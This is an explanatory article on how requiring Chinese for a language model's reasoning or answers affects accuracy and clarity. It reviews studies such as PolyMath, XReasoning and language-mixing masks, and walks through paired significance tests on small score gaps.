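# Requiring language models to answer in Chinese: effects on reasoning accuracy and clarity, and how to test them

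## What it means to require an answer in Chinese

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on patterns it learned from an enormous body of text. Most well-known models can write in both Chinese and English. A user in Shanghai may want the reply in Chinese, and a teacher may want the working in Chinese too, so that pupils can follow it. Researchers have tested whether requiring Chinese makes a model's answers less accurate or harder to read. Their results are easy to misread, partly because "in Chinese" can refer to several different pieces of text, and partly because many of the differences are small.

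### Question, reasoning, answer and grader

A user might ask a model to answer this problem in Chinese: 一支笔3元，小红买了4支，付了20元，应找回多少元？ (A pen costs 3 yuan. Xiaohong buys four and pays with 20 yuan. How much change is due?) The language of the problem is the question language. Many current models write out step-by-step working, called the reasoning trace, before they reply, and the language of that working is the reasoning language. Here the trace might read "Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 yuan, so the change is 20 − 12 = 8." The language of the reply that the user sees, 应找回8元 ("8 yuan in change is due"), is the answer language. This reply meets the user's request even though the model did all of the arithmetic in English.

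A model can reply in Chinese without writing its working in Chinese. *PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on mathematics problems in 18 languages, scored the language of the working and the reply separately. With no instruction about language, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), in its thinking mode, wrote its working in Chinese for 36.2% of the Chinese questions and its reply in Chinese for 76.8%. A text counted only if an automatic detector found exactly one language in it and that language matched the question. Only 1.8% of the replies counted as English, so most of the replies that didn't count as Chinese were probably mixtures, or short texts that the detector misjudged.

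A model may reason in the language of the question for some languages but not for others. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical question answering, HuatuoGPT-o1-72B reasoned mainly in Chinese in all 15 traces examined for Chinese questions, and mainly in English in all 7 examined for Thai questions.

The reasoning language can also affect how the answer is written. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a German question about a river, the Südask. The model answered "Sudask" after reasoning in English but kept the umlaut after reasoning in German. A Chinese name would be at greater risk of error if the model reasoned in English, since many different characters share one spelling in Latin letters.

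The fourth place where language matters is the grader, the person or program that marks the answer. It hardly matters for the pen problem, because the answer can be written as 8 in both languages. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) relied on this in *When Models Reason in Your Language* when they translated a set of hard questions into ten languages. Every answer was a number or an option letter, so the answer key needed no translation. Free-text answers are harder to grade reliably. A strict script may reject 八元 where the key has "8", and another language model used as the grader may be better at marking English than Chinese.

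To find out which language causes an error, an experimenter has to change one and keep the others fixed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Input Understanding*, did this with Alibaba's Qwen3 models (2025), pairing English and non-English questions with English and non-English reasoning in all four combinations. On PolyMath problems of medium difficulty, Qwen3-8B scored 53.6% with everything in English. It averaged 45.9% when the questions stayed in English but the reasoning was in another well-resourced language. That average combines Chinese with French, Russian, Japanese and Korean, so it doesn't isolate the effect of Chinese, but it shows that accuracy can fall even when the model has no foreign-language question to misread.

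### Tokens, reasoning models and training data

Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens. A token is often a word or part of a word in English, and one or more characters in Chinese. Models differ in how they divide a sentence into tokens, so character counts and token counts can give different impressions of a text's length. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) found that, across eight reasoning models, Chinese reasoning used about a quarter as many characters as English reasoning. Much of that difference may come from the writing system, because a single Chinese character often carries as much meaning as an English word.

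A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. It predicts each token from the text so far, including the working it has already written. Working that starts in English therefore tends to continue in English, and a wrong number in the second line can still cause an error in the tenth.

A model that has processed far more worked solutions in English than in Chinese has had more training in continuing an English derivation correctly. Training for reasoning can widen this gap, since *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes current reasoning models as trained to reason mostly in English or, for some of them, Chinese. A model required to work outside its usual language may interpret the pen problem correctly and still make a mistake going from 12 to 8.

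Qi and colleagues name English and Chinese as the two most common languages in the training data of the DeepSeek and Skywork models they tested. Wang and colleagues found that when DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two 2025 reasoning models from China, switched out of the question's language, they mostly switched to English or Chinese. Results for rarer languages are therefore a poor guide to results for Chinese. For example, Qwen3-8B's average score fell to 13.2% when Zhang and colleagues had it reason in Swahili or Telugu about the same English questions.

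There are three ways to impose a language:

- An instruction asks for it in words, either in the prompt or as ready-made opening words at the start of the trace.
- Constrained decoding blocks certain tokens while the model writes, for example all English words.
- Training alters the model itself, for instance with a reward for not switching languages, which *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports for the reasoning models Magistral (2025) and MAI-Thinking-1 (2026).

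### Accuracy and three senses of clarity

Accuracy is the share of questions for which the final answer is correct. Clarity is harder to define, and studies use the word, or similar words, for at least three properties.

Answering in Chinese partly means keeping to a single language. Researchers measure this as language consistency, the share of outputs (or of the text within an output) in the requested language. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) told models which language to use for both the reasoning trace and the answer, then ran a language detector on each separately. On Chinese PolyMath problems, OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model from 2025, answered in Chinese 77.6% of the time at the lowest difficulty and 13.9% at the next. Its traces were rarely in Chinese at any level. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, another small model from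 2025, stayed fairly steady in Chinese on the same problems.

Accuracy alone would not reveal such a collapse, and can even rise while it happens. In Swahili, the accuracy of that DeepSeek model rose from 4.5% on easy problems to 35.7% on harder ones, while the share of its traces in Swahili fell from 89.9% to 1.9%. The model probably solved more problems by switching to a language it reasons in better, which is also the explanation Shafique and Marchisio give.

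Clarity can also mean that the text reads naturally. For the pen problem, a Chinese textbook would print 应找回8元. A model might instead write 她将会收到8元作为找零, which follows the English "she will receive 8 yuan as change" almost word for word. This sentence is grammatical, correct and entirely in Chinese, so it would pass both a language detector and a check against the answer key. A reader would still notice the translationese, which is wording that keeps the patterns of the language it came from. Measuring translationese requires human readers or a model used in their place.

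Finally, a trace is clear if its steps come in an order that a reader can follow. In the pen problem, the 12 has to come before the 8 because the 8 depends on it. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues had one model write reference solutions and another convert each solution into a graph. Each point in the graph is a fact that a solver must establish, and each arrow runs from a fact to one that depends on it. Their score is the share of arrows for which the trace establishes both facts correctly and in a workable order. Missing facts lower the score just as misplaced ones do, so the score measures completeness as well as order. They also used a language model to judge whether a trace had established each fact.

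All three properties matter most when someone has to check the reasoning. Qi and colleagues argue that a reasoning trace is of little use for oversight if the user cannot read its language, even when the answer is right. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about education and auditing. For someone who only wants the result, reasoning in English and replying in Chinese may be adequate.

### When a gap is larger than chance

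At the hardest level of PolyMath, one reasoning model scored 35.2% in English and 32.0% in Chinese. On a set of 125 problems given in both languages, those scores would mean 44 correct answers in English and 40 in Chinese. The 3.2-point difference could mean that the model is worse in Chinese, or it could be due to chance.

Luck affects a model's score in two ways. The model might have scored higher or lower on another 125 problems of the same overall difficulty. Most models also choose their tokens partly at random, and according to *evalci* (2026), two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

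The standard error estimates how far a score would typically move for such reasons. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for questions marked right or wrong, where $p$ is the score and $n$ the number of questions:

$$SE = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

The standard error is about 4.3 points for the English score and about 4.2 for the Chinese score. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, and intervals built this way contain the true value about 95 times in 100. The interval runs from about 27% to 44% for English and from about 24% to 40% for Chinese.

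Those intervals overlap heavily, but comparing them wastes information. It treats the two scores as if they came from different exams. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that a ten-point lead means more when both candidates sat the same paper, because neither can have had the easier questions. A paired comparison uses this by looking at each problem in both languages. Say the 125 problems divide as follows (the split is invented for the example):

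| | Solved in Chinese | Not solved in Chinese | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in English | 34 | 10 | 44 |
| Not solved in English | 6 | 75 | 81 |
| Total | 40 | 85 | 125 |

The language made no difference on 109 problems. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) notes that such pairs "carry no information about a difference". Of the other 16 problems, 10 were solved only in English and 6 only in Chinese. The sign test treats these 16 as coin tosses and calculates how often a split at least as uneven as 10 to 6, in either direction, would occur if neither language had an advantage. This probability is the p-value, here about 0.45. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference statistically significant.

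No split could have made this gap significant. Even if the model had lost four problems in Chinese and gained none, p would be 0.125. A lopsided result can be significant with far fewer questions. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items in which one method alone solves 8, the other alone solves 1, and p is about 0.04.

Pairing cuts the standard error of the difference from 6.0 points to 3.2, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to +9.5 points, where positive values favour English. The difference is not statistically significant, but this does not show that the two languages are equal, because the data are consistent with both a small advantage for Chinese and a loss that any user would notice.

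Using more problems would narrow the interval, and so would averaging several runs of each problem. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a programming test of 164 questions, two typical models must differ by about 11 points to count as different in an unpaired comparison of single runs. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and pairing with averaged runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Repeating a test does not remove the error that comes from which problems were chosen. In PolyMath, the best and worst languages often differ by about 10 points, and Wang and colleagues call these gaps significant because scores varied by only 0.5 to 1.5 points between runs. That comparison ignores how much scores would vary with a different set of 125 problems per level. It also uses the highest and lowest of 18 scores, and noise alone would widen the gap between them.

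Translated copies of a problem do not count as new problems. MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 problems, each in ten languages. When Miller accounted for this repetition in real results from Anthropic models, the standard error of the overall score rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

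## Telling a model which language to reason in

The simplest way to change a model's reasoning language is to add an instruction to the prompt. An experimenter then compares scores with and without the instruction and attributes the difference to the language. This comparison is valid only if the model follows the instruction, and on Chinese questions two of the best-known reasoning models of 2025 often didn't.

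### The PolyMath score

PolyMath has 500 problems, 125 at each of four levels. The lowest level has school word problems from MGSM. The medium level has university exercises, entrance exams and easier competitions. The high level has harder competitions such as AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. The top level has 100 olympiad problems and 25 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. Every problem exists in 18 languages. GPT-4o drafted the translations and people corrected them.

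Wang and colleagues combine the four levels into one score, in which each level has twice the weight of the level below it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{a_1 + 2a_2 + 4a_3 + 8a_4}{15}$$

Here $a_1$ is the percentage of problems solved at the lowest level and $a_4$ the percentage at the top. A model that solved 90%, 70%, 50% and 35%, from the lowest level to the top, would score (90 + 140 + 200 + 280) / 15 = 47.3. Solving one more problem adds 0.43 points at the top level and 0.05 at the lowest.

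Over half of the weight falls on 125 of the 500 problems, so the score is noisier than a plain average. For the imaginary model above, the standard error of a single run is about 2.6 points, compared with 2.0 with equal weights. Even with repeated runs and a paired comparison, a difference of one or two points between conditions could easily be due to chance.

### Three models under instruction

Wang and colleagues tested three 2025 reasoning models: Alibaba's QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode. They ran each model with no language instruction, with an instruction to use the question's language, and with one to use English. The instructions covered both the reasoning trace and the reply. Another version let the model choose its best language, but on average this did no better than asking for English.

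The table gives the results for the Chinese questions. A dash marks a share that Wang and colleagues did not report. A trace counts as Chinese only if the detector found no other language in it.

| Model | Instruction | Score | Traces in Chinese | Traces in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | None | 47.3 | 90.6% | 0.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Use Chinese | 45.9 | 92.8% | – |
| QwQ-32B | Use English | 46.7 | – | 33.2% |
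| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 44.9 | 90.2% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Use Chinese | 45.6 | 91.4% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Use English | 43.3 | – | 20.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 32.6 | 36.2% | 55.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Use Chinese | 34.5 | 84.1% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Use English | 36.0 | – | 99.8% |

Asking for Chinese lowered QwQ-32B's score by 1.4 points but raised DeepSeek-R1's by 0.7 and Claude's by 1.9. The instruction could hardly have affected QwQ-32B's and DeepSeek-R1's scores much by changing their reasoning language, because both already reasoned in Chinese about 90% of the time.

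On the English questions, the instruction to use the question's language asks for English, which all three models already used at least 99% of the time. Their scores still changed, by −1.5 points for QwQ-32B, +1.0 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.9 for Claude. The extra sentence may have affected the models in some other way, or the changes may be noise. Either way, a change of about 1.5 points on the Chinese questions is weak evidence that the reasoning language matters.

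Across all 18 languages, QwQ-32B averaged 47.9 when told to reason in English and 43.4 when told to reason in the question's language, a difference of 4.5 points. The difference on the Chinese questions was 0.8 points. Telugu, Korean, Japanese, Swahili, Bengali and Arabic together account for about 70% of the average difference. In Swahili, telling the model to use the question's language raised the share of Swahili traces from 1.8% to 55.2%, and the score fell from 40.0 to 28.0.

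Asking DeepSeek-R1 to reason in English rather than in the question's language raised its average score by 1.3 points but lowered its score on the Chinese questions by 2.3. Wang and colleagues conclude that asking for English gives the best overall performance. This is true of their averages, but it is poor advice for someone using DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese.

### When the model ignores the instruction

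When QwQ-32B was given Chinese questions and instructed to use English, it wrote 93.8% of its replies in English but only 33.2% of its reasoning traces. DeepSeek-R1 behaved similarly, with 95.0% of replies and 20.4% of traces in English. For most questions, then, the instruction changed the language of the reply but left the reasoning in Chinese or in a mixture, which a check of the replies alone would miss.

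This makes the English condition a weak test for both models. If the instruction moves a share $s$ of the traces from Chinese to English, and each move changes the expected score by $d$ on average, the overall score should change by $s \times d$. QwQ-32B scored 5.2 points higher on the English questions than on the Chinese. Even if reasoning in English closed that whole gap, moving a third of the traces would raise the score by only about 1.7 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. This calculation assumes that the traces that switched were typical and that the instruction had no other effect. The observed change of −0.6 points doesn't show that English reasoning is useless for Chinese questions, because most of the traces weren't in English.

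Wang and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons consistently in one language is harder to switch to another. QwQ-32B's results in Russian fit this. It reasoned in Russian 98.8% of the time with no instruction, and in English only 36.2% of the time when instructed to. Its results in Japanese fit less well, since it reasoned in Japanese 91.8% of the time by default but in English 92.2% of the time when instructed to.

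Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives the best comparison in the experiment because it largely followed the instruction. Its traces were 84.1% Chinese when it was told to reason in Chinese and 99.8% English when it was told to reason in English, and it scored 34.5 and 36.0 respectively. The 1.5-point difference in favour of English is well within the noise. Claude also scored higher with either instruction than with none, so a preference for English reasoning can't fully explain its results.

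### Supplying the first words of the trace

Qi and colleagues used a stronger method in addition to the plain instruction. Their test, XReasoning, has 370 questions in 11 languages. It combines MGSM, problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They tested six open models from 2025: four smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 and two Skywork-OR1 models.

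The plain instruction for Chinese was 请始终用中文思考 ("please always think in Chinese"). In the stronger method, which Qi and colleagues call prompt hacking, they also began the reasoning trace with 应要求，我将开始用中文思考 ("as requested, I will start thinking in Chinese"). The model had to continue from that sentence, and a trace that opens in Chinese tends to stay in Chinese.

This nearly eliminated traces in the wrong language, but accuracy fell on the harder questions. The table shows results for the two largest models. "Match" is the share of traces in the requested language.

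| Model | Questions | Match, instruction | Match, opening words | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, opening words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-32B | AIME | 46.3% | 97.9% | 25.5% | 17.0% |
| R1-Distill-32B | GPQA | 42.3% | 96.6% | 40.3% | 33.4% |
| R1-Distill-32B | MGSM | 94.0% | 98.8% | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | AIME | 32.9% | 95.8% | 44.8% | 29.6% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | GPQA | 32.8% | 94.7% | 53.6% | 39.8% |
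| Skywork-OR1-32B | MGSM | 83.1% | 98.6% | 75.4% | 71.9% |

These losses are far larger than any change on PolyMath's Chinese questions, but they are averages over languages in which the models behaved very differently. Qi and colleagues paired each of the 11 question languages with each of the 11 reasoning languages. The 46.3% for R1-Distill-32B on AIME is the average over all 121 pairings, including some that few users would request, such as reasoning in Swahili about a question written in Thai.

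Chinese is far from that average. With the plain instruction, R1-Distill-32B already reasoned in Chinese on 91.4% of the Chinese AIME questions and 88.1% of the English ones. When asked for French, it reasoned almost entirely in English. When asked for Japanese on Japanese questions, it wrote 80.2% of its traces in Chinese and 8.8% in Japanese. Qi and colleagues had native speakers check such traces, and the speakers confirmed that the model really was reasoning in Chinese.

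For Chinese, the opening words could therefore change the language of only about one trace in twelve. Some of those may already have been in Chinese, because the detector labelled most of them "other", and Qi and colleagues warn that it can misclassify traces full of mathematical expressions. The average loss of 8.5 points on AIME should not be quoted as the accuracy lost by reasoning in Chinese, because it accompanied a rise in matching of more than 50 points, nearly all of it in other languages.

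The same model also switched readily from Chinese to English. On Chinese questions with an instruction to reason in English, 93.3% of its traces were in English, compared with QwQ-32B's 33.2% on PolyMath. The wording may explain part of this difference, because Qi and colleagues wrote each instruction in the language they were asking for, which gives the model text in that language to continue from. But the models and questions also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording. Qi and colleagues found that reasoning in English gave higher accuracy even on questions in other languages, both with the instruction and with the opening words, though the advantage was clearer with the opening words.

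### Training on a few examples

Qi and colleagues also tried to teach R1-Distill-7B to reason in a given language by training it further on 100 or 250 worked solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu, which GPT-4o mini had translated from English. None of the training was in Chinese, but the trained models answered Chinese questions. Their answers show what happens when the question language stays fixed and the reasoning moves into a language the model is weaker in.

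| Chinese AIME questions | Before training | 100 examples | 250 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces in Thai when asked for Thai | 9.5% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Accuracy when asked for Thai | 21.7% | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| Traces in Japanese when asked for Japanese | 27.2% | 94.4% | 96.7% |
| Accuracy when asked for Japanese | 21.1% | 3.3% | 5.5% |

A hundred examples were enough to change the language the model reasoned in, but accuracy fell sharply, and 250 examples recovered only a small part of the loss. On the easier MGSM questions, the extra examples helped when the model was asked to reason in Thai but not in Japanese. With Thai, accuracy on the Chinese questions fell from 65.2% to 45.9% after 100 examples and rose to 57.7% after 250. With Japanese, it fell from 67.2% to 59.3% and then to 53.5%.

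The untrained model mostly ignored the request for Thai and reasoned in a language it handled better, so its task was easier than the trained model's and its 21.7% accuracy does not measure Thai reasoning. The training may also have damaged the model in ways unrelated to language. Training a version on the same 100 solutions in English or Chinese would have separated the two explanations, but all six trained versions were for Japanese, Thai or Telugu.

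### Does the stronger method cost more in Chinese?

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report English and Chinese results separately for both methods. They tested eight models on MMMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and always asked for reasoning in the language of the question. Six models belong to or derive from Alibaba's Qwen family, and two derive from Meta's Llama. They measured language consistency as the share of sentences in the trace in the requested language.

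| Model | English accuracy, instruction | English accuracy, opening words | Chinese accuracy, instruction | Chinese accuracy, opening words | Chinese sentences, instruction | Chinese sentences, opening words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 47% | 40% | 37% | 36% | 85% | 89% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 58% | 58% | 54% | 55% | 87% | 91% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 76% | 72% | 67% | 65% | 85% | 92% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 78% | 80% | 74% | 75% | 88% | 85% |
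| Qwen3-14B | 77% | 71% | 71% | 70% | 67% | 90% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81% | 80% | 78% | 74% | 81% | 88% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 69% | 69% | 54% | 49% | 92% | 78% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 84% | 86% | 76% | 76% | 86% | 87% |

Supplying the opening words lowered accuracy in Chinese by 1.4 points on average, compared with 1.8 points in English, where the models were already reasoning in the right language without them. In Yoruba, a West African language that these models almost never used for reasoning unless forced to, the average loss was about 10 points.

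Qwen3-14B is the only model in the table that reasoned much more in Chinese, with the share of Chinese sentences rising from 67% to 90%. Its accuracy fell by one point on the Chinese questions and by six in English. R1-Llama-8B lost five points on the Chinese questions while using less Chinese in its reasoning. Neither result is what one would expect if the Chinese sentences themselves caused the errors.

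Poor compliance can't explain the English–Chinese gap in this table either. With the plain instruction, the models scored an average of 7.4 points lower in Chinese than in English, although most of them did reason largely in Chinese. The gap averaged 6.0 points for the six Qwen-based models and 11.5 for the two Llama-based ones. More Chinese in Qwen's training data could explain this difference, but the evidence is thin because there are only two Llama-based models.

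### Swapping one trace for another

A model that fails on a Telugu question may have misread the question, reasoned badly, or reasoned well and then given the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues tried to find out which by swapping reasoning traces between languages. They had R1-Qwen-14B reason about the same MGSM problem in two languages, then put the trace from one language after the question in the other and had the model give its final answer immediately.

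With its own traces, the model solved about 88% of the Chinese problems and 28% of the Telugu ones. (These two figures follow from the absolute and relative drops that Zhao and colleagues report in a later test.) With Telugu traces, accuracy on the Chinese problems fell to 40%. With Chinese traces, accuracy on the Telugu problems rose to 87%, almost the same as for Chinese questions with Chinese traces, so the language of the question hardly mattered once the model had a good trace.

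The swap can't show that the problem is reasoning in Telugu rather than reading it. The model wrote the Telugu trace after reading the Telugu question, so any misreading is already in the trace. If the model took "four pens" for "forty pens", that mistake would carry over into the Chinese condition.

A finished trace also usually contains the answer, so the model may only have to copy it. Zhao and colleagues tested this by changing a number in the last sentence of the trace. R1-Qwen-14B answered with the altered number on 54% of the Chinese problems and 26% of the English ones. Accuracy fell by 59 points in Chinese and 22 in English. The 87% on Telugu problems therefore shows mainly that the Chinese traces contained the right answer and that the model could copy it from a trace in another language.

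Copying doesn't explain all of the results. With Telugu traces, the model answered 40% of Chinese problems correctly, 12 points more than for Telugu problems, so the Chinese question helped it recover from some bad reasoning. Zhao and colleagues also translated the traces into English before swapping them. Telugu and Swahili traces usually led to higher accuracy after translation, although their content should have stayed the same, so the language of a trace can affect how well the model uses it, separately from the quality of the reasoning. Any such effect must be small for Chinese in this test, because Chinese traces already led to correct answers nearly 90% of the time.

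### How large the English–Chinese gap was

Without any instruction about language, QwQ-32B scored 5.2 points higher on PolyMath's English questions than on its Chinese ones, and DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each scored 3.1 points higher. None of these gaps is much larger than its likely error. The gaps also depend on the score's heavy weighting of olympiad problems. At the medium level, eight reasoning models averaged 64.7% in English and 64.6% in Chinese. Three did better in English, three in Chinese, and two scored the same in both. Some of the medium problems come from Chinese entrance exams and contests, which may have helped the models in Chinese.

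These gaps date from early 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced all the models tested, and there is no reason to expect the gaps to be the same now. On easy questions, the gap must shrink as both scores approach 100%, so a comparison of current models would need problems as hard for them as the olympiad problems were for QwQ-32B.

The cause of the gap is unclear because the question language and the reasoning language usually changed together. PolyMath's results in other languages help separate the two effects. On questions in German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Indonesian and Vietnamese, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in English over 90% of the time without being told to. QwQ-32B averaged 49.9 across these seven languages, 2.6 points above its Chinese score. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 49.2, which is 4.3 points above its Chinese score and slightly above its score on the English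 questions. Both models scored higher in each of the seven languages than in Chinese.

This is the best evidence in PolyMath that reasoning in Chinese lowered scores. The models did better even when they had to read the question in a foreign language, apparently because they then reasoned in English. But the comparison uses different translations of the problems, and some may be clearer than others. The language of the question also matters. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all its traces for the Telugu questions in English but scored only 43.4, below its Chinese score.

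Zhang and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-8B, in which accuracy fell when only the reasoning language changed, supports the same conclusion, although its average mixes Chinese with four other languages. Claude's results offer less support. On PolyMath it scored 34.8 with English questions and English reasoning, 36.0 with Chinese questions and English reasoning, and 34.5 when both were mostly in Chinese. If reasoning in Chinese lowered Claude's score at all, the drop was probably no more than a few points. The drop may have been larger for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, but it couldn't be measured because most of their reasoning was not in English even with the instruction.

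## Blocking English while a model reasons in Chinese

The software that runs a model can block English tokens, which keeps the model from using English even if it would ignore an instruction to reason in Chinese. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested this on QwQ-32B-Preview, a 2024 Alibaba reasoning model whose Chinese reasoning often contains English words. With English blocked, the model solved fewer problems on one test and more on another.

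### Counting the switches

To count switches between languages, a program has to distinguish English words from mathematical notation. In 比如当 x = 0 时，因为除法会 undefined ("for example when x = 0, because the division becomes undefined"), "undefined" is English but x is not. Li and colleagues first delete formulas, digits, brackets, operators and Greek letters. They then look for runs of Chinese characters and runs of Latin letters, ignoring single letters, function names such as sin, and geometric labels such as ABCD. Each change from a Chinese run to an English one, or back, counts as a switch, so one English word in the middle of a Chinese sentence adds two.

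The experiment used MATH500, a set of 500 school and early university math problems. GPT-4o translated the problems into Chinese, and people corrected the translations. Here, "response" means everything the model wrote, including its working.

| Model | Chinese questions: responses with a switch | Switches per response | Tokens not in Chinese | English questions: responses with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
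| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (2024) | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (2024) | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B (2025) | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% | 0.0% |

The reasoning models mixed languages much more than the ordinary models from the same companies, even though DeepSeek-R1's training included a reward for keeping to one language. Almost all the mixing was English in Chinese responses. QwQ-32B-Preview used Chinese in only 3 of its 500 responses to the English questions.

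The model used less English than the 77.4% suggests, since only about one token in 23 was not Chinese. That figure includes any response whose only English was the heading "Final Answer", which the model sometimes put at the end of a Chinese solution.

Li and colleagues describe four kinds of switch:

- An English word or short phrase replaces a Chinese one, as "undefined" does above.
- The model uses an English technical term, such as "polynomial long division".
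- A stock phrase from worked solutions appears in English, such as "wait a minute" or "Final Answer".
- The model gets stuck and changes to English altogether, for example after writing 或者我哪里理解错了 ("or perhaps I have misunderstood something"). It often still fails to solve the problem.

They argue that "undefined" is more precise than its Chinese equivalents, because 无意义 can also mean "meaningless" and 未定义 can suggest "not yet defined". The English word also takes one token instead of two. The argument about precision is weak because Chinese school mathematics routinely uses 无意义 for division by zero, and nobody reading a solution would misunderstand it. The model may write "undefined" simply because it has seen more solutions in English.

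Longer responses contained more language switches per token, and harder problems led to longer responses. Comparing responses that mix languages with responses that don't would therefore mostly mean comparing hard problems with easy ones. To avoid this, Li and colleagues ran the same problems with English allowed and with it blocked.

### How the mask works

Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose it has just written 因为除法会 and gives "undefined" a probability of 60%, 无 25%, 未 10%, and other Chinese tokens 5% between them (the numbers are invented). The mask sets the probability of "undefined" to zero. It then scales up the remaining 40% so that it adds to 100%, which gives 无 62.5%, 未 25% and the others 12.5%. The model writes one of these tokens, and the procedure starts again for the next one. In general, if $p(v)$ is the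 model's probability for token $v$,

$$q(v) = \begin{cases} p(v)/\alpha & \text{if } v \text{ is allowed} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is the total probability that the model gave to allowed tokens, here 0.4.

Li and colleagues always chose the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, so the scaling made no difference in their experiment. When that token was English, the mask replaced it with the highest-ranked Chinese token. Their program tracked brackets so that the model could still use letters in formulas.

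Taking the top token each time also means that a response with no English should be the same with or without the mask. On the Chinese MATH500 questions, the mask could therefore affect only the 387 responses that mixed languages.

### Opposite results on two tests

On the Chinese version of MATH500, QwQ-32B-Preview solved 90.6% of the problems when it was allowed to use English. Blocking English lowered this by 5.6 points, a net loss of 28 problems out of 500. A paired t-test gave p = 0.0017.

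If the test was two-sided, that p-value implies that with English blocked, the model failed about 54 problems it had solved before and solved about 26 it had failed. The 95% confidence interval for the net loss in accuracy runs from about 2 to 9 points. Blocking English clearly made a difference on this test, but about a third of the answers that changed went from wrong to right.

The second test was 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao, China's college entrance examination. The model did better on these with English blocked. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's training data, where Gaokao questions probably appear mostly in Chinese. They suggest that the model reasons better in Chinese on such questions but still switches to English out of a habit that helps on other questions.

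If they are right, blocking English should lower scores on tests where the model does better in English and raise them where it does better in Chinese. Their unmasked scores fit this. On MATH500 the model scored 92.6% with English questions and 90.6% with Chinese ones, while on the Gaokao questions it scored 84.3% in English and 87.7% in Chinese. But the Gaokao difference is only about four questions out of 118, and the standard error of a single score on that many questions is about 3 points, so chance could easily produce this difference.

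AIME 2024 should provide a sharper test. The model scored 53.3% on it in English and 36.7% in Chinese, so the explanation predicts that blocking English will lower its score substantially. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap is five correct answers (16 in English and 11 in Chinese).

The size of the MATH500 loss is harder to explain. The model scored about 85% when limited to Chinese, 7.6 points below its score on English questions. Allowing English words closed about three quarters of that gap, although they made up only 4% of the text. A few switches to English may have come at decisive steps. Or the mask may have disrupted the model's reasoning, in which case the low score doesn't show that the model reasons badly in Chinese.

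### Predicting which switches help

Li and colleagues also tried to allow the useful switches and block the harmful ones. To tell them apart, they changed the language at a single point in a response, either by blocking a switch the model was about to make or by forcing one where it could have continued in either language. They then let the model finish and compared the result with the original. They counted a switch as helpful if the model reached the right answer only with the switch, and harmful if it did so only without the switch.

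On the Gaokao questions, 382 of the 2,670 labelled switches were helpful, 268 were harmful and the rest made no difference. This is odd, because blocking all English raised the score on this test. Some of the switches were forced, and a few borderline problems may account for many of the labels. The labels also partly reflect chance, since changing any word early in a long derivation can lead the model to a different answer.

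They used the labels to train a probe, a small neural network that reads the main model's internal activity and predicts whether a switch will help. While the model reasoned, the probe blocked switches it predicted would be harmful and forced those it predicted would help. They trained and tested it on five random divisions of each problem set.

| Test | Mean gain | Standard deviation | Best of five divisions |
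|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 1.62 points | 1.01 | 2.70 points |
| Gaokao cloze | 2.92 points | 2.12 | 6.25 points |

The means are more reliable than the best of five results, because choosing the best result partly selects for luck. But the means also rest on few problems. Each test portion was a fifth of the set, or about 24 questions for Gaokao, so a mean gain of 2.92 points is less than one question per division. A probe trained on Gaokao questions raised the MATH500 score by 3.00 points, more than a probe trained on MATH500 itself. The Gaokao probe may have learned something general about switching, but differences this small could also be noise.

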